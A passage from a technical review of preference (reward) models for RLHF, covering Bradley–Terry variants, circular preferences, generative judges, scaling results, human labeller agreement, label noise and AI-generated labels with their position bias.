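| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression and Bradley–Terry models trained from Llama scored 93.0 and 92.7, which is effectively a tie because chance alone can shift a score by about half a point on a test of this size. Plain Bradley–Terry scored slightly lower, perhaps because it ignores how strongly labellers preferred the winning response.

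Using both kinds of label worked best, probably because the comparisons capture differences that the ratings miss. The team trained the model first on ratings and then on comparisons scaled by strength, which raised its score to 93.7.

The methods also produce different kinds of score. Regression scores follow a fixed scale on which 4, the top rating, means "perfectly helpful", so developers can discard every response below a set score. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale. For example, one of NVIDIA's Bradley–Terry models gave the RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

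### Using the strength of a preference

Plain Bradley–Terry treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. The margin and scaled versions in the table use a strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

margin loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

If a labeller called one response much better and the model scores it 1 point higher, the plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. Scaling the loss has the same effect as showing the model the comparison three times. If the gap grows to 4 points, the scaled loss falls to 0.05 but the margin loss is still 0.31, so the margin loss pushes the model towards a wide gap for every strong preference.

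In both versions, the developer decides that "much better" counts for three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues wanted the model to learn these distances from the data. Their method places thresholds along the range of possible score gaps, and each answer on the labeller's scale corresponds to the stretch between two neighbouring thresholds:

P(answer) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

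For example, suppose that "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 3. If the score gap between two responses is 2, the chance that a labeller answers "better" is σ(1) − σ(−0.5), or 35%. The chance of "much better" is 27%, and the remaining 38% is split among weaker preferences, ties and preferences for the other response. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together.

The method needs a penalty on large thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training comparison in the correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Without a penalty, the scores and thresholds could therefore grow without limit.

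They compared the method with the margin and scaled losses and with soft labels, which treat a strong preference as, say, 95% certain and a weak one as 65%. They tested all 12 combinations of three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two HelpSteer datasets and two benchmarks. The main version of their method had the highest average in 7 of the 12. Its mean score across all 12 was 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for soft labels.

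This advantage is modest and varied a lot between set-ups. With the Zephyr model trained on HelpSteer2, for instance, soft labels scored 80.7% on RewardBench and the new method scored 76.8%.

The method did better at predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 new comparisons, its prediction was exactly right 30% of the time and within one step 73% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to the other models after training, the best of them was exactly right 16% of the time.

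In a separate test, it made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. The average score gap on the wrong answers also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. Smaller gaps would be useful in reinforcement learning, where a confident error can train the policy toward worse responses. But the penalty on thresholds may also shrink all the scores, which could explain some of the fall.

### Preferences that go in a circle

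Someone might prefer response A to B for its honesty, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its helpfulness. If each response gets a single score, the scores can match at most two of these preferences, because matching all three would require A to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

A model that takes both responses as input at once can represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. But it has to process every pair separately, and ten responses make 45 pairs. Its output can also depend on which response comes first.

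Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each response gets two numbers, which define an arrow on a flat surface. The predicted preference depends on the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them:

s(A over B) = length of A × length of B × sin(angle from A to B)

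The chance that A wins is σ(s), where s is the model's score for the pair. Swapping the two responses only changes the sign of s, so the order in which they are given does not matter. When each response is represented by two numbers, Bradley–Terry is the special case in which one of the numbers is the same for every response. The two numbers can also be drawn as an arrow. If the arrows for three responses have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. Larger versions use up to eight numbers per response, and the prompt determines how much weight each pair of numbers gets.

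Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of circular preferences from existing data and trained both their own model and Bradley–Terry models on them. Their model predicted all the held-back comparisons correctly, while the Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. Because the researchers constructed the circles, the test shows that their method can represent circular preferences, but not how often real preferences are circular.

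The method also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model and by 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains are unlikely to come from handling circular preferences, since each RewardBench item has only one preferred and one rejected response. The extra numbers may instead make the model more flexible, which would explain why the smaller base model gained more.

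The improvement did not clearly lead to better policies. After three rounds, policies trained with the new method beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry did, but they also wrote longer answers. When the evaluation corrected for length, the Bradley–Terry policies did better in all four comparisons.

### Scoring with the policy itself

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate preference model. It still scores each response, using a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at the start of training. DPO puts this score into the same Bradley–Terry loss, so training makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

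Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary preference models on the TL;DR comparisons in the same order. The DPO scores were less accurate on new comparisons at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. This may be because an ordinary preference model can change a score through its output layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many separate words. The researchers used only one value for the constant, which they suspect may also have contributed.

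### Generative preference models

A generative preference model keeps the language model's normal output and writes its judgement in words. The developer gives it the prompt and both responses and asks which is better. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a fixed phrase naming the better response, which a program can extract.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained such a model on the HelpSteer2 comparisons, using the explanations that labellers had written for their choices. The model learned by ordinary word prediction to produce the labeller's explanation, followed by the labeller's choice. The team included each comparison twice, with the responses swapped the second time, so that the model would not learn to favour one position.

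The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 84.0 for the same Llama model without this training and 91.5 for plain Bradley–Terry. Using up to three explanations per comparison instead of one added 2 points, and swapping the responses added 1.3.

Training on the explanations did not help. A version trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may find better reasons for a choice by itself than the ones people wrote down. They had only about 6,600 comparisons, with free-form explanations, and they caution that more data or more structured explanations could change the result. The experiment is from 2024, so it is also weak evidence about what stronger base models can do.

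A generative model can learn from comparisons without written explanations. The model can write several judgements of the same pair, and reinforcement learning can then make the ones that end in the labeller's choice more likely. But the reward depends only on the final choice, so a judgement that picks the right winner for bad reasons gets the same reward as a sound one.

Generative models are useful when a person makes the final decision, because written judgements are easier to check than a bare number. But they are much slower, since a written judgement can take hundreds of tokens, while a scoring model needs about as much computation as producing one.

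### Larger models and more data

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven preference models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to measure how model size and the amount of data affect accuracy. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. Tripling the number of comparisons has about the same effect as doubling the model's size. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as a single human labeller.

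Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reproduction. Accuracy rose from 62.8% with 1 billion parameters to 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion. The average gain was about 2.2 points per doubling of parameters, and most of the total gain came between 1 and 2.8 billion.

Both projects tested their models mainly on summaries of the same kind of post, labelled by the same group of people. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, asked whether more data also helps on very different comparisons. The team, mostly at Alibaba, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes. It chose Stack Exchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. Models trained on Reddit or Quora did worse on every benchmark. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum alone worked almost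 as well as the full Stack Exchange mix, even for general chat.

The researchers then tracked the loss on 12 test sets as training went on. The results depended on the kind of test:

- On responses with planted flaws, such as a factual error or an answer to a different question, all three models kept improving with more data.
- On questions with a right answer, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any.
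- On subjective preferences, more data did not help at any size. The smallest model did worse than the other two, but the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the one with 7 billion.

The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 labellers and GPT-4. These tests are the closest of the 12 to what a preference model for an assistant has to predict, so the lack of progress on them matters most.

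### Does style explain the missing trend?

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba think style is part of the explanation. Voters and AI labellers often favour long answers with headings, lists and bold text. If a model relies less on these features as it trains, its scores will match their labels less often, which could cancel out the agreement it gains by judging content better.

The models became less dependent on style as they trained. Early on, the main thing they seemed to have learned was that longer answers win. They were right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which voters preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy held steady when voters preferred the longer answer and kept rising when they preferred the shorter one. Larger models also relied less on length and formatting than smaller ones.

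To test whether this explains the flat results, the team controlled for style by fitting a formula that predicts each label from the model's score gap and from differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. Because the formula uses the same style information for every model, any remaining difference between models should come from something other than style.

With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it did slightly worse. Style therefore explains most of why increasing model size had not seemed to help. It does not explain why more data didn't help, since training on more forum votes brought no improvement even after the correction. The researchers call this an open question.

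The HelpSteer2 results also weaken the style explanation. Correcting for style barely changed them, probably because NVIDIA controlled its labelling closely, but they also did not improve with more data.

Overconfidence is another possible cause, since a model's loss can rise when its score gaps grow too wide, even if its rankings get no worse. But the formula also rescales the score gaps, and the trend stayed flat.

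Disagreement among voters could also limit how often any model can agree with their votes, but the models had probably not reached that limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs agreed with 62.8% of the Arena votes, while one trained on 800,000 comparisons from the RLHFlow collection agreed with 66.2%. The gap is approximate because the second figure includes the style correction, but it suggests that the kind of data mattered.

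The most plausible remaining explanation is that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want different things. The researchers suspect a conflict of this kind, and another of their experiments is consistent with it. They used the models to pick the best of 256 responses and had language models judge the picks on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge has no such instruction, the 72-billion-parameter model's results peaked at 600,000 pairs.

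Forum votes were still useful as a first stage of training. The team trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on three sets of comparisons and tested it against a model that had not been trained on the forum data. The table gives accuracy after the style correction.

| Further training data | Arena votes, without and with forum stage | Mathematics, without and with forum stage |
|---|---|---|
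| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 64.8%, 66.7% | 69.9%, 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1%, 66.9% | 72.8%, 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1%, 68.9% | 79.4%, 83.0% |

The forum stage helped far more with mathematics than with Arena votes. It helped least with the largest dataset, much as Askell and colleagues had found with 500 and 5,000 comparisons. On the Arena votes, adding 15 million forum pairs to HelpSteer2 raised accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 3.4 points gained by switching from HelpSteer2 to RLHFlow without any forum data.

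## How often people agree on which response is better

The best model in the style-corrected tests matched 69% of the votes on Chatbot Arena. Whether that is a good result depends on how often two people would cast the same vote. Nobody can check this on the Arena, because visitors write their own prompts and each pair of answers normally gets only one vote. In other projects, several people judged the same comparisons.

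### Agreement rates

Stiennon and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They checked how often their labellers chose the same Reddit summary as one another and as the researchers, leaving out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives similar figures for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues compared crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 pairs of chat replies.

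| Comparisons | Who judged them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, training data | Two labellers | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, training data | A labeller and a researcher | 73% |
| Reddit summaries, both from one early model | A labeller and a researcher | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, both from one early model | Two researchers | 73% |
| News summaries | Two labellers | 67% |
| InstructGPT responses | Two of the labellers who produced the training data | 73% |
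| InstructGPT responses | Two labellers from a separate group | 77% |
| Anthropic chat replies | A crowdworker and a researcher | 63% |

On summaries from one early model, labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The rate of agreement among researchers has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

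Agreement depended heavily on which summaries people were comparing. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF policy, and about 80% of the time when comparing an early model's summary with the poster's own. Labellers' agreement with researchers also varied, from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. When a labeller made a small edit to improve a summary, other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time.

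Labels are therefore least reliable for pairs from a single policy, the kind that a preference model has to rank in reinforcement learning.

Several things may explain the low figure for Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues gave workers little guidance on what counted as helpful and did not select them for agreement. The sample came from a test set that mixed helpfulness comparisons with ones about harmful replies. The researchers also suspect the sample was unusually difficult, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With only 320 comparisons, the figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

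### How filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two choices are equally popular, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. For scales with more than two answers, NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements in proportion to the square of the distance between the two answers. A three-step disagreement therefore counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

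Wang and colleagues calculated kappa at three stages of cleaning the HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings. For the direct comparisons of the same responses, they published figures from before and after filtering. Their figure for HelpSteer3-Preference is from after filtering.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including ratings of responses that NVIDIA had dropped because raters disagreed too much. It also examines MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons with four labels each.

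| Dataset | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | As first collected | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | After clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the closest three | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | After also dropping items with a wide spread | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Closest three, without wide spreads | 0.843 |
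| HelpSteer2-Preference | Closest three, without wide spreads or ties | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Closest three, without wide spreads | 0.890 |
| HelpSteer2, differences between ratings | All | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | All | 0.268 |

Of the two unfiltered HelpSteer2 figures, the 0.489 comes from people's direct choices between responses. For the 0.389, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of one response from that person's rating of the other, so an inconsistency in either rating affects the result.

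Filtering can produce a high kappa even from meaningless labels. Suppose three labellers ignored the responses and picked at random from the six answers on NVIDIA's scale, which runs from −3 to 3 without a zero. In 28% of comparisons, their answers would span no more than 2 points and pass the filter. Weighted kappa for those comparisons would be about 0.8.

The filter would discard nothing even if all five labels were random, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and three answers on the same side of the scale never differ by more than 2 points.

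NVIDIA's labellers had a kappa of 0.489 before filtering, so they were clearly not answering at random. This figure is a much better guide to how often people agree than the 0.84 to 0.89 after filtering. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706, but this rise is harder to interpret because NVIDIA clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable labellers at the same stage as it started keeping only the closest three labels. Some of the rise probably reflects better labelling.

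Kappa also depends on how much the responses vary. For HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, it was only 0.169 before cleaning and 0.428 after. Most responses scored near the top of the coherence scale, so even small disagreements between raters were large compared with the differences between responses.

### What agreement implies for accuracy

A preference model can match a randomly chosen person's choices more often than another person would, so its accuracy can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. Two people may disagree because either one departs from the majority's choice, whereas a model that always predicts the majority's choice disagrees with a person only when that person departs from it.

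For a single pair of responses, let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular one. Two people chosen at random agree if they both pick it or both pick the other:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A model that perfectly predicts the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen person at least as often as two randomly chosen people agree with each other. The size of the gap depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs of responses.

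Suppose average agreement is 73%. At one extreme, people all agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. A perfect predictor is always right on the first group and right half the time on the second, so its accuracy is 46% + 27% = 73%, the same as the agreement rate.

At the other extreme, every pair is equally noisy. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 gives p = 0.84, so the perfect predictor is right 84% of the time. Any other mixture of pairs gives an accuracy between 73% and 84%. For the 67% agreement on news summaries, the range is 67% to 79%.

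Labellers agree more on some comparisons than on others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the TL;DR data. Labellers split 11 to 11 on a pair of summaries about the route for a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary from a pair about dating a married man.

One of Stiennon and colleagues' results suggests that the limit for their data is still towards the top of the range. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they replaced a single label with the majority choice of three labellers. It should rise to about 78% if every pair were equally noisy and researchers chose as labellers do. It should not rise at all if all the disagreement came from pairs on which people split evenly, because the majority choice on those pairs would be as random as a single label. The evidence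 is limited because it comes only from comparisons that had enough labels.

A preference model that is as accurate as a single labeller may therefore still be able to improve by up to about ten percentage points. The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends on how the test was labelled. The majority choice of three labellers is easier to predict than one person's choice, and removing pairs on which labellers disagreed makes the test easier still, so the same model can score higher on such tests.

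These calculations assume that everyone comes from the same group. Anthropic's 63% is the rate at which workers agreed with researchers, so it does not limit how well a model can predict either group. On that sample, the preference model agreed with the workers more often than the researchers did. The largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, perhaps because learning from many workers averages out some of their individual quirks.

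### Disagreement as error

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, such as misreading a post or overlooking a false claim. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with 65% to 80% otherwise. Discussion can reveal details that one person missed, although people may also defer to a colleague.

Occasional random mistakes don't necessarily change which response a preference model ranks higher. If 90% of people would choose response A, but labellers press the wrong button 10% of the time, 82% of the labels still favour A. The score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still ranks higher. But in practice, most comparisons have only one label, and a large model can memorise the wrong labels.

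Noise-tolerant training is meant to reduce the influence of wrong labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that similar responses should have similar labels. During training, their method matches each label with the model's predictions for responses with similar content and ignores the labels that fit worst. Developers set the share of labels to ignore to their estimate of the share that is wrong.

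The researchers tested this on three datasets by flipping 20% of the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. On the original HelpSteer ratings, the average squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.066 with the best earlier noise-tolerant method, and 0.063 with theirs. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, the test shows that the method can tolerate wrong labels, but not that it can distinguish them from unusual opinions.

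Pan and colleagues estimated how much real data is mislabelled, but their estimates have a similar problem. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions, and did not ask people to judge the comparisons again.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 39% |
| SHP | 48% |
| HelpSteer | 4% |
| UltraFeedback | 6% |
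| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% |

The SHP figure more likely reflects the form of the data than the rate of wrong labels. The method labels individual responses as good or bad, but SHP and the Anthropic data only show which of two responses won. The winner of a weak pair may be worse than the loser of a strong one, so labels for single responses can look inconsistent even if every comparison is correct. Random labels would be wrong 50% of the time, so if the SHP figure were an error rate, Reddit votes would contain almost no information about which comment people prefer.

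A low share of flagged labels does not guarantee useful data either. When NVIDIA trained the same Llama 3 model on several datasets, the version trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1 on RewardBench and the one trained on Anthropic's data scored 73.9, even though Cleanlab flagged about ten times as large a share of the labels in Anthropic's data. The datasets also differ in size and content, so noise is only one possible reason for the gap.

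Another approach allows the amount of noise to vary from prompt to prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this by dividing the score gap by a number q, which a small network estimates from the prompt:

P(A beats B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / q)

With a gap of 1, the predicted preference for A is 88% if q is 0.5 and 62% if q is 2. A high q should therefore mark prompts on which choices are less predictable. But the paper includes a proof that q can be higher for one prompt than another just because responses to the first vary more in length, even when the labelled preferences are equally strong. One version of the method corrects for length, but a high q is still not proof that people disagree.

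Labellers can agree closely and still be wrong. If they all miss the same invented fact, they agree perfectly and a majority vote does not correct the error. A shared habit probably explains the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' early experiment, where labellers seem to have favoured sentences they could quickly find in the original text.

### Disagreement as a difference in taste

People can also disagree because they want different things from a response, even when they read both carefully. To look for such cases, Zhang and colleagues took the comparisons on which labellers chose different winners and left out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

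The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from samples of these pairs. A pair can have more than one cause, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What people disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Which of two reasonable readings to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to include | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
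| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too risky | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

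In one example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model describes itself as a server, and in the other it displays a command prompt. In another example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other 53, and either could suit a particular reader.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Preference data as a whole tends to favour longer responses, but some people prefer shorter ones. A model that learns only the average preference will consistently rank those people's preferred responses too low.

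These results suggest that mistakes cause only a minority of the strong disagreements. But the researchers worked out the causes by reading the examples, which is partly a matter of judgement. When three of them sorted the same 50 examples from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A careless choice between a long and a short answer could also be mistaken for a preference about length.

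The share of disagreement that comes from error rather than taste probably differs between tasks. Mistakes are easier to identify when labellers have a written definition of quality, as they did for TL;DR.

### Unstable preferences and unclear questions

Some labels may not express a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. People may also form an opinion on the spot, and their answer can then change with the wording or order of the options.

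The agreement rates above compare different people, so they don't show whether two people who disagree have firm but opposite tastes or might each choose differently the next day. One way to find out is to show the same people the same comparison again later.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These results may not apply well to ordinary helpfulness comparisons, because they concern harm and the researchers expect preferences to be more stable when one response is clearly better than the other.

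Response order may have slightly affected NVIDIA's labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the response they had just read, but the stronger models may also have supplied the second response more often.

Labellers who are each consistent can also disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the same people again would not reveal the problem, because each would give the same answer as before. Clearer instructions could remove some of this disagreement, but they would also impose one meaning of "helpful" on everyone.

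### Modelling divided opinion

If disagreement reflects real differences in taste, a preference model should ideally predict it. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent this, since a small gap between two responses' scores means that people are likely to split. To test whether models use small gaps this way, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters and compared their scores on pairs that people agreed about and pairs they disagreed about.

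One of these models learned from HelpSteer2's average ratings by regression. The mean gap between its scores for the two responses was:

- 1.57 when people agreed on the winner
- 1.34 when different people strongly preferred different responses
- 1.22 across all divided pairs
- 0.86 when most people called the pair a tie.

The score gap for all divided pairs was about halfway between the gaps for clear wins and for ties. For the most divisive pairs, it was nearly as large as when people agreed. Reinforcement learning on such scores would push a policy towards responses that one group prefers almost as strongly as towards responses that everyone prefers.

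The researchers also tested whether a small gap between the two responses' scores could identify pairs on which people were strongly divided, and found that it could not. They measured how often a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing would give 50%. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels reached 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual label did not help.

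Zhang and colleagues' alternative model gives each response an average score and a variance, which measures how much people's opinions of it differ. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve. The model counts a difference below 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the curve so that the predicted shares of these answers match the labels.

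For example, suppose A's average score is 1 point above B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, almost nobody prefers B. If it is 2, about 23% of people prefer B, including 11% who strongly prefer it. A model with a single score per response would treat these two cases alike.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Finding divided pairs, MultiPref | Finding divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
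|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 46% | 48% |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 67.8% | 44% | 49% |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 68.4% | 62% | 58% |
| Predicted share of each rating | – | 65.9% | – | 65% |

Adding a variance made the model better at finding divided pairs without making it less accurate. The last model in the table predicts what share of people would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It found divided pairs more reliably on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate. Even this model would often be wrong about an individual pair, so developers could use it to choose which comparisons should get more labels, but not to replace those labels.

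Other researchers also predict a range of judgements instead of a single verdict. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the idea to language models that act as judges, on the grounds that disagreement on subjective tasks is often reproducible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and models the remaining variation. In its example of valid disagreement, two people prefer the same response, but one rates the rejected response as normal and the other rates it as bad. This is a narrower kind of disagreement than the cases Zhang and colleagues studied.

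Developers who can predict disagreement must still decide what a policy should do about it. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% a long one, always training towards the majority ignores the other 40%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this point about methods designed to include diverse opinions, which can still produce a single answer when several would be acceptable. The policy could ask what the user wants when a request is unclear. It could also adapt to individual users when tastes differ, but pooled comparisons do not show which users prefer which answers.

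### Training with and without contested comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor tested how agreement in the training data affects a preference model. From the TL;DR comparisons with more than one label, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

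The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate and learned fastest. The one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. When people split almost evenly on a pair, its label is close to random, so a model learns very little from it. Pairs on which everyone agrees have reliable labels, but the difference between the two responses is often obvious, so a model learns less about fine distinctions from them.

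The researchers also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
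| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on a range of agreement levels gave the best results for coherence and relevance, but training on high-agreement pairs was much better for factual consistency. The random sample did reasonably well on all four aspects of quality and had the highest average. The choice of comparisons can therefore change which aspects the score reflects, even if overall accuracy changes little.

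The experiment trained only one model on each training set, and other projects have found that the random seed alone can noticeably affect a preference model. The random sample also had a similar mix of agreement levels to the balanced set, so the results are stronger evidence against using only contested pairs than for any particular mix.

Stiennon and colleagues' preference model also became less accurate when they left out low-confidence labels, but this filtering left them with less data. Gooding and Mansoor kept the number of comparisons fixed, so their result suggests that removing harder examples can itself reduce accuracy.

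When each comparison has several labels, developers can reduce random error by taking a majority vote, without discarding contested pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels were more accurate than models trained on every label separately, by 1.5 points on MultiPref and 0.5 points on HelpSteer2. With 500 test comparisons per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. Training on every label made the predictions less extreme. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the average predicted preference for the model's favoured response was 67%, compared with 79% after training on majority labels.

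## Labels made by AI compared with labels made by people

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers have a language model choose the better response instead. Researchers can test an AI labeller by counting how often its choices match people's. They can also train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then ask people which writes better responses.

### How an AI labeller works

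Lee, Phatale and colleagues (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024) labelled pairs of responses with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, without training it for the task. Their prompt gave instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text and the two responses. It ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so the next token should be "1" or "2". The researchers took the model's probabilities for these two tokens and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

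The order of the responses can affect which one an AI labeller prefers. When two summaries swapped places, the largest PaLM 2 model still chose the same position in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest model did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second.

To cancel this position bias, the researchers run every comparison in both orders and average the probabilities. If the model gives response A a probability of 80% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%. If the model ignores the content and always gives 90% to the first response, the average is 50%, and the label carries no information about quality.

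The preference model learns from this average, which is called a soft label. If p is the averaged probability for A, the loss is:

loss = −p × log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) × log σ(r_B − r_A)

With p = 0.6, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. With p = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

A soft label of 60% for A measures the AI labeller's confidence in that choice, not the share of people who would choose A. Lee and colleagues checked only whether the response to which the labeller gave the higher probability was the one a person had chosen.

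They also tried several ways to raise agreement with human labels:

- Asking the model to explain its view before choosing helped slightly. Agreement rose from 77.4% to 78.0% on summaries with detailed instructions, and from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful replies with short ones.
- Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.
- Averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations lowered it from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.
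- Using a larger model made the most difference. The three sizes of PaLM 2 reached 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0% on summaries.

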